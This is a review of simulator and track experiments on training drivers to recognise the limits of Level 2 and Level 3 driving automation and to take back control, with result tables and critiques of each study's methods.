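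Each driver made five motorway drives in a simulator. Thirty seconds into each drive, the car announced that automation was available, whatever the conditions, and the driver had two minutes to decide whether to use it. Conditions were suitable for automation in two drives. The others had potholes, debris in the lane, or glare, which the researchers produced by shining a torch at the screen. The table gives the number of drivers in each group who made the wrong decision.

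| Drive | No training | Owner's manual | Training package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable road in the country | 2 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Suitable road in a busy, built-up area | 1 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Potholes | 11 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Debris | 6 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Glare | 12 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| All five drives | 32 of 75 | 20 of 75 | 18 of 75 |

Untrained drivers decided correctly 57% of the time, compared with 73% for those who had read the manual and 76% for those who had taken the package. Both kinds of teaching were significantly better than none, but the package was not significantly better than the manual, despite taking three times as long. The large advantage that the video course had shown in the online test had almost disappeared.

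Nearly all the benefit came from the drive with glare. Without it, the groups made 20, 19 and 16 mistakes in 60 decisions. Many people would never guess that glare is a limit, but they can apply the fact as soon as they hear it, which is probably why a line in the manual was enough. The manual also helped more here than the written information Boelhouwer and colleagues gave their drivers, perhaps because two minutes gave people a long time to think.

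On the two suitable roads, drivers given the training package correctly switched the system on in 27 of 30 drives, the same rate as untrained drivers. They therefore do not seem to have learned simply to leave it off on every road.

After each drive, the drivers explained their decision, and their mistakes are useful to anyone writing a course:

- **Glare.** Several drivers reasoned that the light wasn't too bright for them, so it wouldn't be too bright for the car. As one put it, "if I can see, so can the automation". A course needs to contradict this belief directly.
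- **Debris.** Nearly all the drivers who got this wrong had noticed the first obstacle. Most of them waited until they had passed it and then switched the system on, without considering that there might be more. They recognised the object but not what it implied about the road ahead.
- **Potholes.** None of the ten package drivers who got this wrong mentioned the road surface. They listed conditions that did suit the system, such as the motorway, the speed and the weather. Either they missed the potholes or they saw them and thought them unimportant, and the researchers would have needed eye tracking to know which.

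None of the 20 clips in the online course showed potholes, although the accompanying text mentioned them. Drivers who had only read the manual saw no clips at all and did slightly better than those who took the course, so the missing clip doesn't seem to explain the result. The drivers who took the course may have run through a memorised list of good conditions and stopped looking for bad ones.

The package made less difference to workload and trust than the study's summary suggests. Drivers who had read the manual found the decisions more mentally demanding than those who had taken the package, but neither group differed significantly from the untrained one. Merriman and colleagues also write that package drivers felt less time pressure and needed less effort, but neither those differences nor the difference in total workload was significant. Trust rose by 3.6 points among untrained drivers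 and fell by 1.5 with the manual and 0.3 with the package, but these changes were too variable to show a difference between the groups.

### Making mistakes on a computer first

The Southampton courses never asked drivers to catch a system that was already running and about to fail. A computer-based course from the University of Massachusetts Amherst did. Roberts and Ebadi (2020), in *Training to Improve Drivers' Behavior When Partial Driving Automation Fails*, took the limits from the manuals of several Level 2 cars and turned them into seven types of situation:

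- sharp curves
- junctions, where the system may not detect crossing traffic
- missing or worn lane markings
- pedestrians and cyclists
- stationary objects, such as road works or a fallen tree
- vehicles with unusual shapes, such as tractors and oversized lorries
- other drivers behaving erratically

The course has three stages, which the researchers call mistake, mentoring and mastery. The driver watches a scene and clicks a button to switch off the automation when that seems necessary. A driver who gets it wrong immediately learns why and what to do instead, then tries the same scene again. In the last stage, the driver has to apply the lesson to a more complicated version of the scene. The idea is that people remember a correction better after making the mistake themselves, and a mistake on a computer does no damage.

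The driver should leave the system on in half of the 14 scenes. This is a much better balance than three in 20, because a driver who clicked every time would be wrong half the time. The researchers built the whole course in PowerPoint, so another instructor could easily adapt it to a different car.

Roberts and Ebadi tested the training course by assigning 36 people to take it, to read a document based on user manuals, or to take a placebo course about other driver assistance features. The placebo was a sensible precaution because any lesson about cars might make people more careful. All participants then drove through ten scenes in a simulator, seven of which required a takeover. Roberts and Ebadi report that drivers who had taken the training course took back control more effectively than either of the other groups and had better situation awareness.

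This result is encouraging because it was measured at the wheel and the course worked better than the manual. It is less certain how well the drivers could apply what they had learned to new situations, because the road works and the oversized lorry in the test matched the training scenes almost exactly. The other scenes varied more. For instance, a cyclist crossed the road in training but rode along the edge of the lane in the test. All the scenes still belonged to types that the course had covered, so the test shows that drivers could recognise another example of a known limit, which is most of what a course can be expected to achieve.

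The test's weak point was that the three scenes needing no takeover showed roads with no hazards, so a driver could have got every scene right by taking over whenever anything unusual appeared. A harder test would include scenes that seem to need a takeover but don't, such as a sharp-looking bend that the car can manage.

### Learning where the limit lies

An experiment from the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in Japan used such near misses. Matsuo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation*, simulated a Level 3 car travelling at 80 km/h. The car could not drive itself when visibility was below 40 metres, a distance it covered in 1.8 seconds, or when a curve's radius was below 230 metres. It could handle thin fog and gentle curves.

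This experiment taught drivers during the drives and tested a feature of the car, so it isn't direct evidence for pre-drive education. But all 45 drivers had also read a manual that gave both thresholds, along with other limits that never came up, and the results show that reading it achieved little by itself.

The drivers were 22 to 28 years old and had never used automated driving. Each made 13 learning drives, and on eight of them the car issued a takeover request ten seconds before it reached a limit. The researchers deliberately made the cause hard to guess. In one scene, the car issued the request because of a sharp curve ahead, but there was also thin fog, which a driver could easily have blamed. Other drives had thin fog or a gentle curve and no request, so an attentive driver could learn what the car could handle.

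Three groups of 15 drivers heard different messages:

- **Request only.** The voice said "Take over!" and nothing more.
- **Request with its cause.** The voice said "Sharp curve, take over!" or "Thick fog, take over!"
- **Cause and reason.** Drivers heard the same request. Five seconds after they had switched the system back on, the voice also explained why it had needed help. For fog, it said that the car has difficulty recognising lanes and vehicles when it is impossible to see more than 40 metres ahead.

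On the fourteenth drive, the car approached a curve with a 150-metre radius in clear weather, this time without issuing a request to take over. The system switched itself off at its limit, and a driver who did nothing would hit the guardrail about a second and a half later. Afterwards, everyone took a 13-question test on whether the car could drive itself in various combinations of fog and curve.

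| Result | Request only | Request with its cause | Cause and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took over before the system switched off | 4 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Collided | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Median score on the written test | 9 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |

The first column is the most useful for a course designer. These drivers had read the exact limit and then experienced eight requests, four of them for sharp curves, yet 11 of the 15 were still waiting for the car when it gave up control. Reading the limit and then experiencing requests without explanation did not teach most of them to recognise it.

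The middle column gives a reason for caution about written tests, because a driver can know that the car can't handle a 150-metre curve and still wait for a takeover request. Hearing the cause raised the median score from 9 to 12 but produced only one more early takeover. Across all 45 drivers, those with higher scores tended to take over sooner, but the correlation was modest, at 0.35.

Adding the reason seems to have changed that, though the experiment doesn't prove that the reason itself was responsible. Drivers who heard it took over significantly earlier than those who heard only the request, but the difference in timing from the group that heard the cause narrowly missed significance. The explanation also repeated the 230-metre threshold after every request, while the other groups had read it only once. This repetition may explain much of the effect. The explanation did not seem to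 make the drives feel harder, as the groups' workload ratings did not differ significantly.

This seems inconsistent with the Tsukuba finding that drivers respond faster after learning about scenes than about functions, but timing may explain the difference. The Tsukuba drivers had to work out beforehand what a fact about lane detection would look like on the road. The Nara drivers had just driven through the fog or the curve and were no longer busy taking over, so they only had to connect the reason to a scene they had just experienced. The exercise above also puts the experience before the explanation.

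Several features made the final test easier than a real silent failure would be. The drivers had met an equally sharp curve in clear weather four drives earlier. A road sign gave the radius of each curve, so they could compare it with the number they had learned. They also had no secondary task. In a real Level 3 car, a driver may be reading and would miss both the sign and the curve. The results therefore apply best to drivers who are watching the road, as Level 2 requires.

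A course could use the same sequence in a simulator before the first journey: a series of short drives, some within a limit of the automation and some beyond it, an explanation after each takeover, and then a drive on which the warning fails. Nobody has yet shown that the lesson would last until the driver needs it, since the Nara drivers trained and took their test in the same two-hour session. Drivers also need separate practice at taking over, because recognising the curve is only part of the task.

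### Could a display do the job instead?

Some engineers would rather avoid the need for training by having the car display what it has detected and what it is about to do. Drivers could then see when the car was nearing a situation it couldn't handle, without having to remember a lesson. The display would be there on every journey, even for someone who had borrowed the car and taken no course.

A dashboard display works well for limits that the car can measure. In *Improving Drivers' Behaviour When Partial Driving Automation Fails*, Ebadi (2020) tested three dashboards with 42 drivers in a simulated Level 2 car. Drivers with a simple dashboard took back control an average of 1.5 seconds before reaching the hazard. The average was 4.1 seconds with a basic redesign, similar to the dashboards in cars of the time, and 6.4 seconds with an advanced one that also showed the shape of the road ahead.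 Most training could not give drivers that much extra time. Curves are an easy case, however, because a car can find their radius on a map. Matsuo and colleagues add that cameras and radar can measure the density of fog.

A car can't warn its driver about a hazard it hasn't detected. If the system misses a traffic cone, for example, the dashboard can't show it. Drivers most need to recognise these failures for themselves. Ebadi gives this limitation as the reason for developing a training course as well as a display.

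A display might still help indirectly, by showing that something is missing. If the car marks every object it has detected and one pedestrian has no mark, the driver can conclude that the car isn't going to stop. Wang and colleagues tested this idea in the experiment with visible and hidden hazards. They simulated a Level 2 car with a display that appeared to lie over the road ahead, and gave each of four groups of 12 drivers a different version:

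- coloured boxes around the objects that the car had detected
- a green line showing the path that it planned to take
- both the boxes and the line
- neither

Each driver then experienced six failures in which no alarm sounded. When the car failed to detect a pedestrian, either the box was missing or the green line ran straight through the person, depending on the version.

The displays had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over successfully, but the researchers did find an indirect one. Drivers with a display rated their own awareness of the situation more highly, and drivers with higher ratings were more likely to succeed. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because drivers gave the ratings after each event, and someone who has just avoided a pedestrian will naturally feel more aware than someone who has just hit one. Wang and colleagues partly acknowledge this when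 they warn that knowing the outcome can affect the answers. However, the groups were small, and the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The task was certainly not too easy for a display to help, since darkness and hidden hazards both reduced the success rate considerably.

Two other findings count against replacing training with a display. Boxes alone produced higher awareness ratings than boxes and a planned path together, so adding information can make a display worse. The planned path also raised trust, even though the car failed six times without warning during the drive. On a scale where the average was about 46, drivers who saw the path rated their trust about 16 points higher than those with no display, and those who saw both path and boxes rated it 21 points higher. The path, shown as a green line, seems to have reassured drivers even when it led into an obstacle.

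Drivers also have to learn to use such a display. They can notice that a pedestrian has no box only if they have seen the pedestrian, so the display can't replace looking at the road. They must also know that a missing box means the car may not brake, which isn't obvious to someone who thinks the boxes are decoration. Before the experiment, Wang and colleagues gave every driver a practice run with the display they were about to use, including a silent failure. Someone who buys a car with such a display would need the same practice.

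If a car has this kind of display, the recognition exercise should therefore include it. The scene could show three people on a street with boxes around two of them, and drivers would have to predict what the car will do about the third.

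## Practising the takeover itself

After a takeover request, or after noticing trouble on their own, the driver still has to stop what they were doing and take steady control of the car. A driver who knows every limit of the system can still do this badly. They might grab the wheel before looking in the mirrors, or glance up, judge that there is plenty of time and finish typing a message.

### Knowing what to do and having a routine for it

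Shaw, Large and Burnett (2020) explain in *Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles* that a driver who has only learned how the car works must recall the facts, work out what they imply and then decide what to do. A driver can recall a memorised routine much faster, which is why pilots learn checklists for emergencies. But a bare list of actions is hard to remember and hard to adapt when the situation doesn't quite fit it. Shaw and colleagues therefore taught the reasons first, and then a short routine that drivers always start when the car issues a takeover request. They hope it will become as automatic as "mirror, signal, manoeuvre", which British drivers learn in their first lessons.

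Experience alone may not produce a good takeover routine. Shaw and colleagues describe an earlier simulator study at Nottingham in which drivers made a daily commute in a Level 3 car for a week. Their steering in the ten seconds after taking over was poor at first but improved during the week. However, they also began to carry on with their secondary task for longer after each takeover request and made less effort to find out what was around them.

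### CHAT, a routine for a planned takeover

The Nottingham routine is CHAT, which stands for check, assess and take over.

1. **Check.** Drivers start with themselves. They ask whether they are tired, put the phone or tablet somewhere safe, return the seat to its driving position, make sure they can reach the pedals and switch off any interior lights. Then they look for hazards, in all the mirrors and in the blind spot.
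2. **Assess.** They work out where the car is on the road, how fast the vehicles around it are going and whether any are getting closer. They also consider the road surface, the weather and what comes next, such as a bend or an exit.
3. **Take over.** Only now do they take the wheel and pedals.

The course that taught CHAT was a 15-minute narrated slide presentation. The first half covered the levels of automation, the limits of a Level 3 car and the driver's role. The second half introduced the routine and then showed a busy road from above. Learners had to pick out everything the driver of a blue car would need to check and assess, and a commentary then gave an expert's answer. They rehearsed the routine in their heads, and nobody coached them through it at the wheel.

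Shaw and colleagues tested the course on 24 experienced drivers. Eleven took it, and the other 13 spent the same 15 minutes reading a manual modelled on Tesla's. Everyone then had a five-minute test drive on an empty road, with one takeover.

The main drive included about ten minutes of automated driving, and participants could bring whatever they liked to occupy themselves. Most brought phones, tablets, laptops or something to read. The car gave them 60 seconds' notice to take over, after which they had to move left through traffic and leave at the next exit. As the request appeared, another car closed in and tailgated them, clearly visible in the mirrors, until they took control.

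| Average, unless stated otherwise | CHAT course | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| First glance at the road or mirrors after the request | 7.3 seconds | 21.3 seconds |
| Last glance at the secondary task, or last use of it | 9.1 seconds | 32.5 seconds |
| Mirror checks between the request and manual driving | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| Drivers who saw the tailgating car | 10 of 11 | 3 of 13 |
| Pause between the final mirror check and starting to change lanes | 4.3 seconds | 2.2 seconds |

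These are large differences for 15 minutes of slides. The average driver in the manual group took more than half of the notice period to put the secondary task aside for good. One driver in that group looked in the mirror and still didn't notice the tailgater.

Five drivers in the CHAT group and three in the manual group were not doing a secondary task when the request came. This imbalance doesn't seem to explain the result. Even if all eight looked up instantly and were counted as zero in the averages, the remaining drivers would have averaged about 13 and 28 seconds, a gap as wide as before.

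Shaw and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups afterwards in how smoothly drivers steered and accelerated, how well they held their lane or how close they came to other vehicles. They point out that each driver met slightly different traffic, so there was no single correct manoeuvre to compare, and that the course taught no car control. Both are fair points, but the benefit to safety remains unproven. The course improved how well drivers looked around them, which is what it taught, but the tailgater never did anything that would have caused trouble for a driver who missed it.

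The experiment also can't separate the effect of the routine from that of the explanations that came before it. The University of Nottingham's *Driver training essential to meet demands of automated vehicles of the future* (2020) acknowledges that the rest of the course probably motivated drivers too, and that a checklist does not replace knowledge, training and practice. Giving drivers only a card with "CHAT" printed on it can't be expected to produce the same results.

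The notice period is a more practical limitation. With CHAT, drivers make eight kinds of checks and assessments before they touch the wheel, which is reasonable in 60 seconds. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot gives drivers ten seconds. A driver who first looked up after 7.3 seconds would have less than three left, although the Nottingham drivers knew they had a minute and might have hurried with less. CHAT suits a planned takeover, such as an approaching exit, but a driver with only a few seconds needs something shorter.

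### A shorter routine for six or ten seconds

In 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, tested such a routine at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou). It has three stages:

1. **Look.** The driver leaves the secondary task and scans the key areas around the car.
2. **Take control.** The driver either brakes or steers, which switches the automation off, or looks for the automation button and presses it.
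3. **Choose a manoeuvre.** With the automation off, the driver keeps watching the traffic and decides whether to brake, change lanes or accelerate.

The important difference is that CHAT drivers assess the road and plan their next move before taking control, while drivers using the Guangzhou routine take control after a quick scan and work out the rest while driving. With six seconds' notice, there is probably no alternative. The drawback is that drivers briefly control the car before they know what to do, so they need to hold it steady while they work that out.

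The 48 participants had held a licence for no more than a year, had driven less than 5,000 km in the past year and had never used driver assistance. Their average age was 22. The researchers divided them into three groups of 16:

- **Basic instruction.** These drivers learned only how to operate the system.
- **Knowledge and attitude.** These drivers discussed recent crashes and learned what a Level 3 car can and can't do, and how a demanding task slows a takeover. One example was a 1987 airliner crash in Michigan, which illustrated what can happen when an interruption breaks into a task. They also studied accident videos, and Chinese law on who is liable if a driver responds too late.
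- **Knowledge, attitude and practice.** These drivers had all of that, learned the three stages and then practised four takeovers in the simulator. After each one, they heard how quickly they had responded and how accurately they had carried out the takeover.

All three groups, including the first, had already met one takeover request in a practice drive before the training.

In the test, each driver faced four requests on a road with a 120 km/h limit, two with a time budget of six seconds and two with ten. A voice announced either roadworks, which they had to steer around, or dense fog. Until then, they worked at one of two tasks on a screen. One was two-digit arithmetic, which they could pause. In the other, numbers appeared at a fixed pace, and drivers had to keep selecting the number before the current one.

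| Result | Knowledge and attitude, compared with basic | Practice as well, compared with basic | Practice as well, compared with knowledge and attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover reaction time | 0.85 seconds shorter | 0.82 seconds shorter | No significant difference |
| First look at the road | Sooner | Sooner | No significant difference |
| Average distance from the lane centre | No significant difference | 11 cm smaller | No significant difference |
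| Share of time looking at the task screen before the request | 14.6 points lower | 22.8 points lower | No significant difference |
| Arithmetic problems completed | No significant difference | Fewer | Fewer |
| Workload rating for the takeover, out of 20 | No significant difference | 2.4 points lower | 1.6 points lower |

Trust in the automation did not differ significantly between the groups. At 120 km/h, a driver who reacts 0.82 seconds sooner gains about 27 metres, which is a useful margin when the driver has only six seconds to respond.

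### How much of the gain came from practice

None of the gain in speed came from practice, since the drivers who had only talked about takeovers were as quick as those who had practised four. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to the attitude lessons, which stressed the driver's responsibility, though the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the lessons on the car's limits. On these results, a course designer who wants only a faster response could leave out the practice.

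Part of the gain in speed may come from drivers already watching the road when the request came, rather than from a better takeover. Before the request, both of the more fully trained groups spent much less time than the basic group looking at the task screen and much more looking at the road ahead. The attitude lessons warned drivers about the risks of neglecting their "supervisory duties", and the researchers described the driver's job in the test as supervising the car. Supervising is the driver's job at Level 2, but someone who bought a Level 3 car to get some work done will probably not keep glancing up for months because of one lesson.

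In the Nottingham experiment, the CHAT drivers averaged 38 mirror checks during the ten minutes of automated driving, compared with 16 in the manual group, because their course had told them to stay aware of the traffic and their route. The better-trained drivers in both experiments were already better prepared to take over when the request came, so neither experiment shows how well the training would work for a driver absorbed in a film.

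Practice further reduced engagement with the task. Drivers who practised made over a third fewer glances at the task screen than either of the other groups and solved fewer arithmetic problems. Yet they took over no sooner than drivers who had the same lessons without practice.

The evidence that practice helps drivers hold a steadier lane position is weak, although this is the benefit a designer would most expect. Wang and colleagues conclude that practice brought an improvement over both other groups, but their analysis showed an improvement only over the group given basic instruction. Even that result is doubtful. They say they corrected for the number of groups, because testing several pairs raises the chance of a false positive, but the published p-value of 0.023 is what the test gives without this correction. With it, the value would be about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of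 0.05. Lane position is also an awkward measure for the roadworks scene, where drivers had to leave their lane.

The claim that practice widened drivers' scanning needs similar care. The researchers measured the area enclosing all the points a driver looked at before the request. The paper reports that, during the arithmetic, this area was larger by 0.21 in the practised group than in the knowledge-and-attitude group, and larger by 0.19 in the knowledge-and-attitude group than in the basic group. The practised group should therefore be 0.40 ahead of the basic group, but the paper gives 0.10. At least one of the three figures must be wrong, so none is safe to quote. The paper's discussion also says scanning was wider in both tasks, but the analysis found no difference between the groups when the numbers came at a fixed pace.

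The figures for how long drivers looked at the roadsides and sky are more reliable because they are consistent with one another. Drivers who had practised spent 5.5 percentage points more of their time looking there than drivers who had only knowledge and attitude training. They also looked more at the rear-view mirrors. The published differences are inconsistent, but none is larger than 0.3 points, or about a fifth of a second per minute. So practice probably widened drivers' scanning while they could set the pace of their task, but there is little sign that it taught them to use their mirrors.

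Lower workload is the most convincing result of the practice. Practised drivers found the takeovers easier than either of the other groups, which makes sense because they had just done four of them. The CHAT drivers, who had no practice, reported more time pressure than the manual group, despite having a full minute. A driver who feels less rushed may have more attention for the traffic, though this experiment didn't test that.

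Two features of the design make all these comparisons less certain. The practised group received everything the second group did plus four takeovers, so its training was longer, and the extra simulator time alone might have helped. The experimenter who delivered the training also knew which group each driver was in. An instructor who expects a group to do well may teach it with more enthusiasm, though this knowledge could hardly affect how the simulator timed reactions. Wang and colleagues tested everyone straight after training, so they don't know how long the effects last.

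### One long session or several short ones

If practice helps, a driving school or dealership has to decide whether to fit it into one visit or spread it over several. People often remember a skill better after spaced practice. Yao (2021), in the University of Tsukuba thesis *Improving Driver Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, tested spaced practice with a simple routine in which drivers calm down, check carefully around them, then take over safely and smoothly.

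The 45 participants, aged 19 to 58, formed three equal groups. One had a training session on each of days two, three and four. Another had all three sessions on day four, and the third had none. Everyone took the same test on days one, four and eleven, in which they were playing Tetris when the car issued a takeover request because of roadworks, a broken-down car or a vehicle cutting in. The training used different scenes from the test, so drivers couldn't pass by remembering the training scenes.

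Neither schedule made drivers take over faster. This agrees with the Guangzhou result, where practice made drivers no faster than the lessons already had. Yao suggests that the first reaction to a request is close to instinct. Some of the 16 drivers in another experiment in the thesis said they had instinctively put their hands on the wheel or a foot on the brake when the request came. If so, an instructor has little to gain from drilling that movement and should concentrate on what the driver sees before and just after it.

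Lane-keeping improved between the first test and the second in all three groups, including the one with no training. The untrained drivers had practised too, because each test contained three takeovers. They may have learned to take over more steadily or remembered the scenes, which were the same every time. Yao acknowledges that this learning could have hidden an effect of the training.

The thesis does claim one benefit. Across the three tests, the sharpest turns of the wheel were gentler in both trained groups than in the untrained group. But one of those tests came before the training. If the training had caused the difference, the gap should have grown afterwards, but the analysis found no significant sign that it had. The drivers in the trained groups may already have steered more smoothly.

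The two schedules did not differ significantly on any measure, and all the groups performed about as well a week later as they had on day four. With 15 drivers per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage for spaced practice. Such an advantage might also appear only after a month or more, which is closer to the time between requests for someone whose car rarely issues them. For now, no evidence justifies making customers come back three times.

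### How many takeovers to practise, and what to put in them

No experiment here compared two practice takeovers with four or with ten, so the right number is unknown. Four or five is a sensible starting point. The practised drivers in Guangzhou had five, counting the one in the introductory drive. Yao's untrained drivers improved after a first test that included only three takeovers, on top of their introduction to the simulator. In the earlier Nottingham study, drivers controlled the car significantly better on the second day than on the first. These results suggest that much of the benefit comes from the first few repetitions, at least for handling the car.

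The content probably matters more than the number. Drivers who repeat an easy takeover on an empty road may learn that they can grab the wheel without looking, much as the week-long commuters seem to have done. Each trial should therefore contain something that the driver has to find before acting, and should continue until the car has completed a manoeuvre. A session for a Level 3 car could look like this:

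| Takeover | Notice | Situation | What the instructor looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 seconds | The exit is approaching in light traffic | The driver puts the phone away and says each step of CHAT aloud |
| 2 | 10 seconds | Roadworks close the lane, with a car in the blind spot | The driver sees the car before moving over |
| 3 | 10 seconds | Fog lies ahead and another car is close behind | The driver slows down gradually |
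| 4 | 6 seconds | A broken-down car blocks the lane | The driver steers no more sharply than necessary |
| 5 | 6 seconds | The satellite signal fails on a clear road | The driver holds the lane and drives on |

This sequence is an illustration, and no study has tested it. The notice periods should match those of the car the driver will use. Short notice periods need separate practice because people handle them differently. Yao compared sudden system failures, in which the automation switched off as it issued the takeover request, with system limits that left drivers more time. Drivers reacted faster to the failures, without needing to be told to hurry, but steered more roughly.

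Feedback on a practice takeover should begin with what the driver saw rather than how fast they responded. The Guangzhou drivers heard their response times after every trial, yet practice did not make them any quicker than the lessons alone did. Timing drivers may even encourage them to touch the wheel before they look. Asking "What was behind you?" takes a few seconds and needs no eye tracker. Only 3 of the 13 Nottingham drivers who had read the manual could have answered that question correctly.

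The secondary task has to be absorbing, or drivers will wait for the chime and practise a takeover that begins with their eyes on the road. A task whose pace the driver cannot control works well. In Guangzhou, drivers looked around during pauses in their arithmetic, but had much less opportunity to do so when the task was a stream of numbers. An instructor could have the driver read messages aloud as they arrive, and issue the takeover request in the middle of one.

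All three experiments used Level 3 cars that issued a takeover request, so they are less useful for training Level 2 drivers, who may get no request. Practice for these drivers should follow directly from the recognition exercises. The driver spots the fading lane markings, takes the wheel before the car drifts, and drives on through the stretch that the system cannot handle.

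## Choosing between a manual, a video, a simulator and practice in the car

A manual costs almost nothing per extra reader, while practice in a car takes an instructor, a vehicle and somewhere safe to drive. That extra expense makes sense only if drivers go on to handle the car better. Researchers have found it much easier to show that training improves what drivers know than how they handle the car.

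The media differ mainly in what the driver does during the lesson.

| Medium | What the driver does | Limits it can cover | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual or leaflet | Reads | Any, in words and pictures | Very low per driver |
| Video | Watches | Any that someone can film or animate | Low per driver once it exists |
| Interactive tutorial | Answers questions and learns whether the answers were right | The same as a video | Low per driver, but more work to write |
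| Simulator or virtual reality headset | Acts and sees what happens | Any that someone can program, including failures that end in a crash | Equipment, and usually a member of staff |
| Car with an instructor | Acts, using the real controls | The few that are safe to stage | Car, instructor and track time for every driver |

The categories overlap. A video that stops to ask questions is an interactive tutorial, and a passenger who watches an instructor drive is doing much the same as someone watching a video. An experiment that compares a video with a practice drive therefore changes both the setting and how much the driver does. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University separated these two factors in 2025, in the most thorough comparison of media so far.

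### Adding feedback or advice to a video

Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025) describe two experiments in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding*. They wrote it for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity that American and Canadian motoring clubs help to fund. They taught drivers about three systems, all based on those in a 2023 Hyundai Elantra:

- adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a gap to the vehicle ahead
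- lane keeping assistance, which steers the car back when it starts to drift out of its lane
- a Level 2 system, which combines cruise control with continuous steering

The first two are Level 1 systems, so the driver is still doing part of the driving while they are on.

The first experiment kept the medium the same and varied the content. Sixty drivers were split into three groups of 20, and all watched a video on what each system does, how to switch it on and off, and where it stops being reliable. One group saw only this basic video. Another saw a longer version that also covered the driver's behaviour, such as trusting the system too much, losing track of the traffic, or assuming it was safe to use a phone. The third group saw the basic video and also got feedback on a knowledge test that everyone had taken beforehand. A computer marked their answers and gave the correct ones, and a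 researcher talked them through their mistakes.

After the video, everyone took the knowledge test again. The table shows how much the average scores rose, in percentage points.

| System | Basic video | With material on driver behaviour | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 11.9 | 10.8 | 29.2 |
| Lane keeping assistance | 5.7 | 10.2 | 12.4 |
| Level 2 system | 15.0 | 11.7 | 15.8 |

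Feedback raised knowledge the most overall, as Zhang and colleagues conclude, but nearly all of its advantage came from cruise control. The feedback group started lowest on that system, at 62% compared with 70% and 75% for the other groups, and finished highest, at 91% compared with 82% and 86%, so its low start explains only part of the gain. For the Level 2 system, feedback added less than a point to what the basic video achieved.

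A bigger problem is that the test used the same questions before and after the video, so the feedback group had already heard the correct answers. They may well have understood the systems better too, but the scores can't separate understanding from memory. A course that includes feedback should use new questions in its final test.

The drivers then made nine short drives in a simulator. On-screen instructions told them which system to switch on, and they were to switch it off when they thought it had reached a limit. One drive only checked that they could work the buttons, and another took them into fog. In the remaining seven, these shares of drivers made the right decision:

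- **Heavy traffic, with cruise control:** 98%
- **A speed limit that fell from 55 to 40 mph, with cruise control:** 92%
- **An ordinary road where lane keeping assistance could stay on:** 78%
- **A sharp curve on a country road, with cruise control:** 73%
- **A moderate motorway curve that the Level 2 system could manage:** 58%
- **Faded lane lines, with lane keeping assistance:** 48%
- **A dark tunnel, with cruise control:** 43%

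The kind of training made no significant difference. Each group decided correctly between 68% and 72% of the time. Drivers who switched a system off after it had reached its limit took about ten seconds in every group, so those who had scored best on cruise control were no quicker to act.

The training may still have helped, since every group received some and the study had no untrained group for comparison. The test also gave drivers little reason to act, because the researchers wanted to test understanding rather than reactions and had programmed the systems to keep working beyond their limits. A few drivers said afterwards that they had sometimes left a system on because nothing was going wrong. Owners may well come to ignore a limit in the same way, but the score therefore reflects both what drivers knew and what they thought was worth doing.

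Only one of the drives that tested judgement, the motorway curve, used the Level 2 system, and the right choice there was to leave it on. The first experiment therefore did not test whether a better video helps people switch off a Level 2 system in time.

The one apparent benefit of the material on driver behaviour was that drivers who had seen it wandered less within their lane. The standard deviation of their lane position was 36 cm, compared with 42 cm for the basic video and 45 cm for feedback, though only the difference from the feedback group was clearly significant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the material made people more cautious. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the analysis seems to have treated about 350 measurements from 60 people as if each came from a different driver.

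### Watching or doing, on a screen or on a track

In their second experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the content the same and varied the medium. They recruited another 60 drivers and put 15 in each of four groups:

- **Video, watching.** Drivers watched a video from start to finish.
- **Video, answering.** Drivers clicked through an interactive version, with questions and clips of situations on the road.
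- **Car, watching.** Drivers sat in the passenger seat of the Hyundai while a researcher drove three laps of a test track, one for each system.
- **Car, driving.** Drivers drove the three laps themselves, with the researcher beside them.

The track was a one-mile oval that included two of the automation's limits: a work zone where barrels hid the lane lines, and a sharp curve with a 25 mph sign. There was no other traffic, and the researcher could only describe the other limits, such as fog and rain. Zhang and colleagues point out that real-world training in a car would also be restricted to a few situations.

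They report that the car produced larger gains in knowledge than the video, after adjusting for what drivers already knew. The adjustment is reasonable, since people who start with a high score have less left to learn. Without it, every group's average score across the three systems rose by about 14 percentage points. The two car groups together finished about four points ahead of the two video groups, but they had started almost four points ahead. A designer who moves a course from a screen to a car therefore shouldn't expect visibly higher scores.

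The results for the Level 2 system are more useful. Drivers who only watched the video gained the least, at 6.7 points. Those who answered questions during it gained 13.3, those who watched from the passenger seat 16.7, and those who drove 14.4. Adding questions to the video did roughly as much good as using a real car.

Everyone then drove in the simulator with each system in turn and met nine limits. At each one, they had to switch the system off or, for lane keeping assistance, press its button to show they had noticed. The table shows how many of the 15 drivers in each group made the correct decision.

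| Limit | System | Video, watching | Video, answering | Car, watching | Car, driving | All 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp curve | Cruise control | 8 | 11 | 10 | 8 | 37 |
| Dark tunnel | Cruise control | 12 | 12 | 8 | 9 | 41 |
| Heavy traffic | Cruise control | 12 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 54 |
| Vehicle ahead hiding a lane line | Lane keeping | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Faded lane lines | Lane keeping | 14 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 49 |
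| Fog | Lane keeping | 13 | 14 | 11 | 11 | 49 |
| Rain | Level 2 | 14 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 45 |
| Sharp curve | Level 2 | 11 | 12 | 15 | 14 | 52 |
| Work zone | Level 2 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 35 |
| Total | | 96 of 135 | 94 of 135 | 90 of 135 | 92 of 135 | 372 of 540 |

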